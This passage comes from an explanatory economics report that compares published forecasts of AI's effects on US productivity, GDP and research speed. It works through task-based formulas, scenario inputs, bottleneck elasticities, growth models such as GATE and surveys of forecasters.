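0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.068

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, from the Stone Center at MIT, Acemoglu's university, compares the inputs. The last column below shows each input's share of the gap, calculated from the logarithm of each ratio because the ratios multiply.

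| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can help with | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Saving per task | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 | 100% |

Almost half of the gap comes from exposure. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from the 2023 ratings of tasks, and another task-based study that Aghion and Bunel cite gives a similar 18.5 percent. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from researchers who rated the human abilities that jobs require. Those researchers did not estimate a share of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume it would also be about 60 percent. The higher figure may be closer to the truth for today's models, but it has weaker support than any other input in the table.

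The next third comes from the share of suitable tasks that firms will find worthwhile to do with AI. Acemoglu uses 23 percent, an estimate for computer vision at the costs of the time. Aghion and Bunel object that using it for a whole decade assumes AI will get no cheaper. The researchers who made the estimate also projected that the share would reach about 50 percent within ten years if costs fell 22 percent a year, and about 80 percent if they halved every year.

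Aghion and Bunel have the better argument here, because Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than in either projection. The cost of fitting AI into a firm's systems may not be falling that fast, however.

The two savings figures differ mainly because Aghion and Bunel included a trial on programmers that Acemoglu left out. The task in that trial seemed too narrow to him, so he averaged the other two.

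Aghion and Bunel's result also depends on where they set each input within the range they consider reasonable: 18.5 to 68 percent for exposure, 23 to 80 percent for profitable use, and 27 to 40 percent for savings. These ranges allow for TFP growth of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. Their estimate of 0.68 points, which they call a median, uses the top of the savings range and nearly the top of the exposure range. The midpoints of all three ranges give 0.43 points a year.

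They also estimated AI's effect from history. Labor productivity in Europe grew 1.3 percentage points a year faster during the spread of electricity in the 1920s than before the First World War. In the United States, it grew 0.8 points faster during the computer boom of 1996 to 2007 than in the preceding decade. They conclude that AI should add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. Their 0.68 points of TFP growth would be about 1.0 points of labor productivity growth, which is inside that range. This agreement is weak support, because other inputs from their ranges would have given anything from 0.1 to 1.9 points. The historical estimate also uses no data on AI, so it assumes that AI will raise growth about as much as electricity or computers did.

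### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues use the same rule for their modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, with inputs for the start of 2030. They express the saving as a log gain, so their values of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80 correspond to cost cuts of 26, 36 and 55 percent.

| Case | Tasks affected | Diffusion share | All work done with AI | Saving in the formula | Labor share | TFP gain |
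|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, ten years | 20% | 23% | 4.6% | 0.27 | 0.535 | 0.66% |
| Aghion and Bunel, ten years | 60% | 50% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.57 | 6.8% |
| Modest, by 2030 | 20% | 20% | 4% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.7% |
| Substantial, by 2030 | 30% | 40% | 12% | 0.45 | 0.60 | 3.2% |
| Extreme, by 2030 | 50% | 60% | 30% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 14.4% |

The fourth column is the product of the two before it. Aghion and Bunel, whose forecast is in the middle of the published range, expect AI to do as large a share of all work as in the extreme scenario. That scenario is extreme because AI reaches this share by 2030 instead of within a decade and saves more each time it is used. In the modest scenario, AI adds about as much to TFP by 2030 as Acemoglu expects in ten years, so all three scenarios are faster than Acemoglu's forecast.

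The columns' definitions differ slightly. Acemoglu, like Aghion and Bunel, considers the share of exposed tasks for which AI would be profitable, as though firms used AI for all of a task or none of it. Korinek and colleagues count each instance of a task separately, so a firm can review some contracts with AI and others without it.

The MIT Stone Center spreads the scenarios' gains over the six years from 2024 and gets 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points a year. In the extreme scenario, AI has added less than half a percent to TFP by mid-2026, so nearly all of the gain must come in the next three and a half years, at about 3.5 points a year, well above the six-year average. In the last of those years TFP grows by 7.3 percent, compared with 1 percent without AI.

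The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI and has an interest in people expecting large effects from it. The authors, who used Claude as a research and writing assistant, state that the views are their own. They call their three scenarios "not predictions", give no probabilities for them, and write that none can be ruled out today. They also published their equations and inputs, so anyone who distrusts a number can replace it. Moll and Imas, economists who doubt the company's bolder claims, cite the model as evidence against double-digit growth, because growth gets that high only in the extreme scenario.

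### Which inputs come from measurements

Korinek and colleagues give a source for every input, so readers can separate the measured inputs from the assumed ones. Where a cell has three values, they are for the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios.

| Input | Mid-2026 value | Basis | 2030 value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | 0.14 | Measured from Claude use | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.5 | Assumed, within the range of the 2023 ratings |
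| Diffusion share | 0.10 | Based on a survey of firms, lowered by judgment | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.6 | Assumed |
| Log gain per task | 0.30 / 0.35 / 0.45 | Assumed, guided by trials and leading firms | 0.30 / 0.45 / 0.80 | Assumed |
| Labor share before AI | 0.60 | Conventional US figure | 0.60 | Same |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 0.50 / 0.75 / 0.90 | Assumed; 0.50 is close to current chatbot use | Unchanged | Assumed |
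| New tasks per automated task | 0.50 / 0.25 / 0 | Assumed; 0.50 is close to recent history | Unchanged | Assumed |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.5 | Taken from other economic studies | 0.5 | Same |
| Elasticity of capital supply | 3 | Assumed; half of a published long-run value | 3 | Same |

The first four rows are the inputs to the TFP formula. The others mostly determine how the gains affect wages, investment and GDP.

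The diffusion share combines a measurement with a judgment. In late 2025, 18 percent of US firms used AI, and those firms employed 32 percent of workers. A firm counts as a user even if it uses AI on only a few tasks and only some of the time, so both percentages overstate the share of work done with AI. Korinek and colleagues chose 10 percent for the diffusion share. Choosing 5 or 20 percent would have halved or doubled their estimate of AI's current effect.

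With the mid-2026 values, the formula gives:

0.60 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 ≈ 0.0025

0.60 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.45 ≈ 0.0038

On this estimate, AI has raised US TFP by about 0.25 to 0.4 percent in total, which is less than five months of normal growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge from national data that AI's effect on productivity growth has been small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. Their conclusion is compatible with the estimate but is only a loose check on it, since a gain of 0.4 percent would be hard to distinguish from zero or from 0.8 percent. Estimates based on Claude data can also be much higher. *AI Economics* (2026) describes one, built on the same framework, of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year.

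For the extreme scenario to come true, the 0.38 percent would have to become 14.4 percent, a rise of about 38 times:

(0.60 / 0.10) × (0.50 / 0.14) × (0.80 / 0.45) ≈ 6.0 × 3.6 × 1.8 ≈ 38

Measured in logarithms, wider diffusion accounts for 49 percent of the rise, a wider range of affected tasks for 35 percent, and larger gains per task for 16 percent. The substantial scenario requires an 11-fold rise, and the modest one requires a roughly threefold rise.

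A 38-fold rise in three and a half years means doubling about every eight months. Models' time horizons have doubled faster than that, but about half of the required rise would have to come from people using AI more, which time horizons don't measure.

### When the measure of reach is a measure of use

The diffusion half may be understated, because the 0.14 figure for affected tasks is Anthropic's observed exposure, which is also based on usage. If hardly anyone gives Claude a task, the measure counts that task as zero, even if Claude could do it well. The measure averages 0.22 in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and 0.01 in all others.

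The formula then multiplies this figure by the diffusion share, which also measures use. The 10 percent diffusion share comes from a survey of firms in general, but it should cover only the tasks for which people already use Claude. The rate of AI use on those tasks is probably higher, so the current gain may be larger than 0.25 to 0.4 percent. Korinek and colleagues also call the 0.14 conservative, partly because its data are from late 2025.

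A second problem is that the values for 2030 have a different basis. The extreme scenario's 50 percent is near the high end of the 2023 ratings of what language models could help with, some of which included help from software that developers had yet to build. Some of the rise from 14 to 50 percent could therefore come from people starting to use AI for work it could already help with, rather than from AI becoming capable of new tasks.

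The product of the two inputs is easier to interpret because it is the share of all work done with AI. It is 1.4 percent in mid-2026 and 30 percent in the extreme scenario, a 21-fold rise. If AI can already help with half of all tasks, the current diffusion share must be 2.8 percent to give the same 1.4 percent. On that assumption, diffusion accounts for 84 percent of the 38-fold rise, and larger gains per task account for the rest.

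Better models would still matter, since firms adopt a tool faster when it makes fewer mistakes. But the extreme scenario depends mostly on how quickly people hand work over to AI, so a forecaster cannot defend it with test scores alone.

No one can measure the 2030 inputs now, and people disagree widely about them. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. About 30 percent thought AI would not speed up even the tasks it is best at, while 49 percent thought those tasks would take half the time or less. The researchers ran each complete set of answers through the model. In the middle half of the results, GDP in 2030 was 3 to 19 percent higher than it would be without AI.

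### Objections to the rule and its inputs

The objection that Acemoglu's forecast assumes AI stays near its 2023 level applies to his inputs, not his formula, since anyone can rerun the formula with higher inputs. If AI helped with half of all tasks, people used it for half of those, and it saved 45 percent of the cost each time, the formula would give productivity growth of 6.0 percent over ten years instead of 0.66 percent. But these higher inputs are partly guesses about future models and firms, while most of Acemoglu's come from published measurements, even if those are now old.

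Another objection is that the rule counts savings on existing work but ignores new tasks and products. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, notes that Acemoglu's framework has four channels through which AI could affect productivity. His estimate uses two of them, automation and helping workers with their current tasks. If AI led to a cure for a common disease, the calculation would leave out most of the benefit.

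Korinek and colleagues include new tasks, but only as work that partly replaces the jobs AI takes over, so these tasks change who gets paid but add no new kinds of output. They also leave out what AI does for people at home, though GDP excludes most of it.

Nobody has a good way to measure products that don't exist yet, which is one reason to leave them out. Many would also take more than a few years to reach the market, so the omission is more reasonable in a forecast to 2030 than in one over ten or twenty years. Still, new products worth 0.66 percent of GDP more than they cost to make, or about $200 billion a year in the United States, would match Acemoglu's entire estimate.

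The rule is also accurate only for small changes. When a task gets much cheaper, its share of total costs changes, and so should its weight in the formula. For large savings, Korinek and colleagues use an exact version. Leaving aside faster research, which adds little in their model, it is:

TFP ratio = [(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *md* + *md* × e^(−(1 − σ)*a*))]^(−1 / (1 − σ))

The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily the economy buys more of whatever gets cheaper. The paper sets σ to 0.5, so cheap tasks can't easily stand in for expensive ones. As AI makes a task cheaper, the economy spends a smaller share of its money on it, and further savings on it add less to productivity. In the extreme scenario, this lowers the TFP gain from 14.4 percent to 13.0 percent, and research brings the published total to 13.4 percent.

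If σ were 2 instead of 0.5, the same inputs would give 22 percent. The paper acknowledges that estimates of σ range from below one to above one, so the simple rule's result could be too high or too low.

The difference grows as AI improves. With a σ of 0.5, even if AI did 30 percent of all work for free, TFP would rise by 49 percent at most, because the other 70 percent would still need workers, while the simple rule has no such limit. For the savings in most published forecasts, though, the simple rule's error is much smaller than the tenfold gap that comes from the choice of inputs.

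Errors of this type have been large in the past. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) found in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* that allowing for changing cost shares almost triples the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. They also found that changing shares took 20 percentage points off US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014, because sectors that improved slowly took up a growing share of spending.

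A more detailed model of the economy doesn't necessarily lead to a very different forecast. In *Miracle or Myth?*, OECD economists put task savings, exposure and expected adoption into a model with many sectors that buy from one another. They forecast that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. That range falls between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's, which both came from one line of multiplication.

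### From TFP to GDP

GDP usually rises more than TFP because higher productivity attracts investment until the return on capital falls back toward its normal level. If labor receives 60 percent of income and workers keep the same tasks, GDP eventually rises about 1.7 times as much as TFP (1 / 0.6).

The ratio is higher in the three scenarios because AI also takes over tasks from workers and requires a lot of computing equipment to run.

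| Scenario | TFP | Capital stock | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +0.7% | +2.3% | +1.6% |
| Substantial | +3.1% | +13.8% | +8.3% |
| Extreme | +13.4% | +56.3% | +32.4% |

In the substantial scenario, the economy has 13.8 percent more capital than it would without AI. Capital earns about 40 percent of income, so this adds about 5.5 percent to output. Adding the 3.1 percent from TFP gives 8.6 percent, but the actual GDP gain is slightly smaller because some displaced workers are still looking for jobs. Most of the GDP gain therefore comes from the extra capital.

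That gain depends on how quickly the economy can build and finance the equipment. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in what owners earn from renting it out. They acknowledge that this is faster than five years of saving at historical rates would allow, but they assume it because investors around the world pay for data centers, which can be built in a year or two.

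With a response of 1 percent instead of 3, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 percent higher than without AI, and the average wage is 9 percent lower instead of 10 percent higher. With the same AI, GDP would be 43 percent higher if investors supplied any amount of capital at the normal return.

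## Forecasts of double-digit growth

The task formula gives a one-time gain, so growth that stays above 10 percent a year needs a continuing source of gains. Forecasters who expect such growth rely on two mechanisms. Machines may replace workers so completely that the number of workers no longer limits output, and AI may speed up research, including research on AI.

Trammell and Korinek reviewed the theory of how automating production and automating research would affect growth. They conclude that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate even if people still did all the research. They also conclude that automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

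### When machines do the work

At present, a firm that buys more machines also needs people to work with them. If labor earns 60 percent of income, doubling all capital while the workforce stays the same raises output by a factor of about 2^0.4, or 32 percent. If machines could do every job, doubling the machines would double output. Growth would then depend on how much of its output the economy invests and how much each machine produces:

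growth = (share of output invested) × (output per dollar of capital) − (share of capital that wears out)

In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20 percent of its output, that 5 percent of capital wears out each year and that the capital stock is initially worth 2.5 years of output. Each dollar of capital therefore yields 40 cents of output a year. With these values, an economy run entirely by machines would grow by 3 percent a year (0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05).

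Full automation therefore isn't enough for very fast growth. The machines would also have to be very cheap for the work they do. To grow by 30 percent a year with the same investment rate, the economy would need $1.75 of annual output from each dollar of capital, more than four times today's level.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* argues that forecasts of explosive growth are a trivial consequence of a "knife-edge" assumption. Growth continues forever only if output rises fully in proportion to capital. If land or minerals hold output back even slightly, growth eventually fades.

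That is correct for the very long run, but it matters less over a few decades. Suppose output rises with capital to the power 0.95 instead of 1, and capital at first grows by 30 percent a year. After capital has grown a thousandfold, it would still be growing by about 20 percent a year. A more serious problem for forecasters is that these models assume full automation from the start.

### How GATE gets to 30 percent

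*GATE* (2025), by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, simulates how an economy might reach full automation. The simulated economy spends part of its output on computer chips and on research into better chips and AI software. This spending raises its effective compute, the amount of computing it can do, adjusted for software efficiency. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

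Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do. GATE places all tasks on one line from simple to complex. AI starts taking over tasks at one level of compute, *C*₀, and can do all of them at a higher level, *C*₁. Leaving aside any tasks it could do before *C*₀, the share it can do in between is:

*f* = (log *C* − log *C*₀) / (log *C*₁ − log *C*₀)

Each tenfold rise in compute lets AI do another quarter of all tasks if *C*₁ is 10,000 times *C*₀, but only another eighth if *C*₁ is 100 million times *C*₀.

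In GATE, the economy uses some of its compute to train models and the rest to run them as "digital workers". The number of digital workers on a task equals the compute assigned to that task divided by the compute needed to do one worker's share of it. GATE adds these to the human workers and combines all the tasks into a total labor input. Labor, ordinary capital and a fixed factor such as land produce output, and the economy invests part of that output in more chips and research.

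Epoch AI reports that in the default run, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI does only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI to do about 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

Several of GATE's assumptions favor fast growth. A single planner with perfect foresight directs all investment, displaced workers move at once to the tasks that AI can't do, and AI developers never run short of training data. GATE doesn't model physical tasks separately, so more compute eventually automates plumbing as well as accounting. Users can make the planner uncertain about AI progress or stop workers from changing tasks, which slows growth.

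Other assumptions in GATE lower its growth forecasts. In the model, AI does not speed up research in fields such as medicine or materials, and productivity has no other source of growth. GATE's high growth rates therefore come mainly from adding digital workers. The date of any takeoff depends heavily on how much compute full automation would take, which GATE has to assume.

### What happens when AI does half the tasks

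GATE includes bottlenecks, because tasks that only people can do limit the value of everything else. Their strength depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), as in the exact TFP formula. With an elasticity of 0.5 and tasks of equal importance, total labor input is:

labor input = 1 / (average of 1 / amount of each task)

Suppose people do one unit of every task, so labor input is 1. AI then makes half of the tasks free and unlimited, so their terms in the average fall to zero. If people keep doing one unit of each remaining task, the average is 0.5 and labor input only doubles, to 2.

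If the displaced workers all move to the remaining half of the tasks, people do two units of each. The average falls to 0.25, and labor input rises to 4.

For any share of free tasks *f* and any elasticity σ below 1, labor input rises by a factor of (1 − *f*)^(−σ/(1 − σ)) if workers stay put, and (1 − *f*)^(−1/(1 − σ)) if they move. The table also shows the result for an elasticity of 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti use.

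| Tasks AI makes free | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |

Output rises as much as labor input only after the economy has built enough capital to match, and only if land and other fixed inputs don't limit production. If labor earns 60 percent of income and capital stays the same, quadrupling labor input multiplies output by about 2.3.

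The table helps explain GATE's default result. When AI does 30 percent of tasks and workers move to the remaining tasks, labor input roughly doubles at an elasticity of 0.5. If that happens within five years, labor input grows by about 15 percent a year, even though people still do most tasks. Bottlenecks limit the total gain at each stage of automation, but the growth rate also depends on how quickly the economy reaches that stage.

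### How much the assumptions matter

Jones and Tonetti apply similar reasoning to current spending. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. If AI made all of it free and limitless, GDP would rise by only about 2 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. They also consider cognitive work worth a third of GDP. Making all this work free would raise GDP by just under a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3 and by half with 0.5. With 0.75, GDP would rise to 3.4 times its current level. They hold the other inputs constant in these calculations.

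To estimate growth over time, they first had ChatGPT research which tasks US firms had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". By these estimates, machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kinds of tasks. If machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

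They then projected this process forward and also allowed it to speed up research. If machines keep improving as they have in private business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be if growth had stayed constant.

In another projection, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then starts at 4.2 percent and passes 6 percent by 2030. If machines eventually take over every task, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. No real economy can have infinite income, so the model stops being usable at that date.

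The projections are based on a measurement, but a weak one. The historical estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If firms automated tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. With the original answers and an elasticity of 0.5, it rises to 6.2. Jones and Tonetti also call their numbers preliminary.

Growth figures may also take decades to show whether growth will become explosive. In the private business projection, an economy that will eventually automate every task looks the same for the next 75 years as one that will always leave 3 percent of tasks to people. In the long run, growth becomes explosive in the first economy, while in the second it slows to about the rate at which people improve at their work. Under these assumptions, ordinary growth in 2040 would not rule out explosive growth later.

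### Fast growth without robots

Skeptics often point out that AI does much less physical work than office work. People who expect fast growth can reply that AI could cause a large surge in growth without robots if it took over computer-based work quickly. The bottleneck formula shows how quickly it would have to do so. By Korinek and colleagues' count, 62.4 percent of US workers are in cognitive occupations. The table shows what would happen if AI took over all of that work at no cost.

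| Elasticity | Displaced workers | Total rise in labor input | Yearly growth if it takes 10 years | Yearly growth if it takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Stay out of other work | 2.7 times | 10% | 5% |
| 0.5 | Move to other work | 7.1 times | 22% | 10% |
| 0.3 | Stay out of other work | 1.5 times | 4% | 2% |
| 0.3 | Move to other work | 4.0 times | 15% | 7% |

The reply is therefore sound, given its assumptions. In three of the four cases, labor input grows by at least 10 percent a year for a decade without any robots. Output could grow as fast if investment kept up, but this rapid growth would end once AI had taken over the work.

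It also requires AI's share of all work to rise from about 1.4 percent, the figure implied by Korinek and colleagues' inputs for mid-2026, to more than 60 percent in ten years. The 62.4 percent includes the work of doctors, nurses and teachers, so AI could not do all of it through a computer. The most favorable cases also need many office workers to move into physical jobs. Of the unemployed people from cognitive occupations who found work from 2010 to 2019, only 19 percent moved into other occupations.

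A second reply is that robots may come later, but automated researchers would develop them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) quote a version of this argument in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* According to the quoted passage, robotics may take longer and regulation could slow the use of AI in medicine and law, but once AI can do AI research, millions of automated researchers could remove the remaining obstacles. If so, the skeptics' list of things AI can't do today matters much less, and the forecast depends on how well AI can improve AI.

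### Conditions for fast growth and present AI

Moll and Imas doubt that all the assumptions behind explosive growth hold in practice. GATE's equations and the objections to them suggest several conditions that researchers can at least partly test with current evidence.

For double-digit growth, AI has to be able to do a large share of all tasks. Current models do many office tasks well, but the best score on the Remote Labor Index in July was 15.8 percent, and people rarely use Claude for tasks in manual occupations. Current AI doesn't meet this condition, though its capabilities are growing quickly.

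AI also has to replace workers instead of only helping them, or the number of workers will still limit output. Korinek and colleagues cite Anthropic data in which about half of the use of Claude's chat service looks like delegation, where the user hands over a task. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, the figure is about three-quarters. This is evidence that AI is replacing workers in single tasks, but a person who delegates a task may still have to specify it, check the result and do the rest of the job.

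Double-digit growth also requires producers to expand the supply of chips, power and data centers fast enough. In GATE, rapid expansion costs more, but Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that this may not fully capture limits on electricity and advanced chipmaking. AI's low running costs today are weak evidence that supply can keep up, because AI does only a small share of the economy's work and those costs could rise if demand for digital workers surged.

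In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas asks who will buy the output if AI takes over most work and the share of income that goes to wages collapses. Firms that expect weak demand may stop investing, and the economy could shrink. GATE can't produce this outcome because its planner keeps investing whenever that raises later consumption. Owners of capital could spend or invest the income that workers lose, so the economy wouldn't necessarily shrink. AI currently does too little of the economy's work to test either possibility.

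If each of these four conditions independently has an 80 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four is 41 percent. But the conditions are probably not independent. AI that could do most tasks might also help build power plants and chip factories, which would raise the chance of meeting all four.

### When AI research speeds itself up

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they plan to use their current models to develop their next ones. This will lead to ever faster progress only if the extra research done by better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

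Suppose AI does all research on AI software, and each doubling of the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months, the third takes 6.75, and so on. These times add up to no more than 48 months, however many doublings there are, so efficiency in the equations becomes infinite after four years, which economists call a singularity.

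If each doubling instead needs three times as much research as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27. Progress slows even though AI does all the research. The threshold in this example is a factor of 2, at which every doubling takes a year.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues extend this reasoning to many research fields at once. In their model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, so better software could help chip designers, whose chips would then help software researchers. They call this the technological feedback loop. Higher output also pays for more research, which they call the economic feedback loop. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than diminishing returns.

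They then ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent it if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. This fits the bottleneck table, where raising the share of automated tasks from 90 to 99 percent multiplies labor input at least tenfold at an elasticity of 0.5. But the simulation starts with fully automated software research, so it doesn't estimate when AI companies will get to that point.

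The result also depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find, and people who study this are unsure. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers three feedback loops. It gives about a 50 percent chance that better AI software alone would keep progress accelerating. The figures are about 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for making more chips. Making more chips of a known design needs fewer new ideas, which may be why its odds are highest.

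Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress at today's pace into one. This estimate comes from models with uncertain inputs and is not a measured frequency. It concerns AI progress rather than GDP growth.

Many of these models assume that growth is slow because the world has too few researchers. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, Philip Trammell says growth may also be slow because firms have too little reason to pay for research. If rivals can quickly overtake a new product, a firm may not invest much in developing it, however cheap AI researchers become.

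### Measurements inside AI companies

Companies can try to measure the simulation's most important input, the share of AI research that AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models. If those models overrate newer models, as the AI judge for the Remote Labor Index did, the 26 percent figure is too high and the rise was slower than estimated. But the rise from below 1 to 26 percent is so large that rating errors probably don't explain all of it.

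Even if the 26 percent is accurate, its effect on progress could be modest. If that work required no human time or computing and people did the same amount of everything else, the bottleneck formula with an elasticity of 0.5 gives 1 / 0.74, or 1.35 times as much research. If the researchers who used to do that work all moved to the other tasks, the result would be 1.8 times as much. In practice, people supervise Claude's work, and it uses computing that researchers could use for experiments.

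Code is a similar case. Kwa's estimate that eight times as much code gives Anthropic about 2.8 times as much research output corresponds to an elasticity of 1, so enough code can make up for a shortage of anything else. If coding used to be half of the work and the elasticity is 0.5, the result is lower or higher depending on what researchers do with the time they save:

1 / (0.5 / 8 + 0.5 / 1) ≈ 1.8 if the other half of the work stays the same

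1 / (0.5 / 8 + 0.5 / 2) = 3.2 if researchers double the other half

In both cases, each further increase in code adds less. Going from 8 to 16 times as much code raises the figure only from 1.8 to 1.9, because researchers still have to choose what to test, wait for training runs and interpret the results.

The most direct evidence of faster progress is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has been twice as fast since October 2025. AI may have contributed a lot to this, but more spending on computing or a single breakthrough could also have caused it. OpenAI's agents finished less than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves. That is far from the full automation in the simulation, which would also have to include deciding which tasks are worth doing.

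If AI doubled the speed of research only once and new ideas became harder to find, progress could return to its earlier pace. To show that a feedback loop is sustaining itself, a company would therefore have to find that each generation of models speeds up research by more than the last, after allowing for growth in computing and staff.

Other fields show little sign of such a loop so far. AI Frontiers noted in May 2026 that US patents per researcher had not visibly turned upward and that drug approvals were not getting faster. Both measures respond slowly, so they are weak evidence against recent effects. Software could check the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, but drug developers still have to wait for patient trials.

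### Why research adds little in the Anthropic Institute's model

Anton Korinek co-wrote both the paper in which a singularity occurs within six years and the Anthropic Institute's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, in which faster research has little effect by 2030. Even in the Institute's extreme scenario, faster research raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent.

In that model, research receives a fixed share of GDP, apart from a slow increase that would happen without AI. By 2030, the extra GDP in the extreme scenario gives research 32 percent more resources, which raises the growth of ideas from 1.67 to about 2 percent a year. Because most of the extra GDP arrives after 2027, the faster growth has little time to add up.

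Diminishing returns limit the longer-run effect too. Korinek and colleagues use evidence from past research to estimate that 1 percent more research eventually raises the stock of ideas by about 0.35 percent. If research stayed 32 percent above its normal path, the stock would end up about 10 percent higher, but only after decades.

The model leaves out the feedback that produces the singularity. In the model, research makes people more productive but doesn't improve AI or enable it to take over more tasks. Korinek and colleagues instead set AI's progress in advance, including any gains from AI improving itself. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, and say that the effect of research in their model is probably a lower bound. The model therefore can't rule out a research explosion, though it does show that ordinary research spending, even in a much richer economy, would not cause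 one by 2030.

### Which links are measured

The table separates the parts of these forecasts that researchers can compare with current data from those they have to assume.

| Link in the forecast | Present basis |
|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI does | Rough estimate from Claude use and surveys of firms |
| Share of AI research that AI leads | One company's estimate, with its own models as raters |
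| Recent pace of AI progress | Measured on benchmarks, but the cause is unclear |
| Compute needed to do every task | Assumed |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Estimated from past technologies, with widely varying results |
| Movement of displaced workers to other tasks | Measured in normal times, assumed for mass displacement |
| Rate at which AI research gets harder | Uncertain estimates from past progress |
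| Robots that can do most physical work | Assumed, or left out |
| Enough investment and demand | Assumed |

The measured parts of these forecasts mostly cover how far automation has come and how fast it is advancing. Double-digit growth for a decade could follow if AI took over cognitive work fast enough, and current measurements make the starting point of that forecast reasonably clear. Growth that keeps accelerating depends much more on how quickly AI research gets harder, which is uncertain. AI companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how much computing and staff time each successive improvement in their software took.

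## Expert surveys and the record of earlier forecasts

Nobody can measure how firms will use AI in 2030, so every long-range growth forecast depends partly on judgment. Researchers can compare many people's judgments in a survey and check earlier forecasts against what has happened since.

### What forecasters expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI experts worked at AI companies or on AI policy. Superforecasters are people who have made unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments.

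The survey took eight hours on average, and about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted completed it. Only two of the 69 economists who took part came from the pool of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. The 69 were younger and more often European than the economists invited, so the researchers weighted their answers by experience and region.

The researchers described three levels of AI capability that the world might reach by the end of 2030:

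- Under slow progress, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Under moderate progress, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere people can.
- Under rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and AI researchers can finish years of work in months or even days.

A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, but firms need not have adopted it.

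On average, economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 13 percent, and the public gave it 18 percent. The table shows each group's median forecast of average yearly growth in US GDP, both overall and assuming rapid AI progress.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid progress |
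|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

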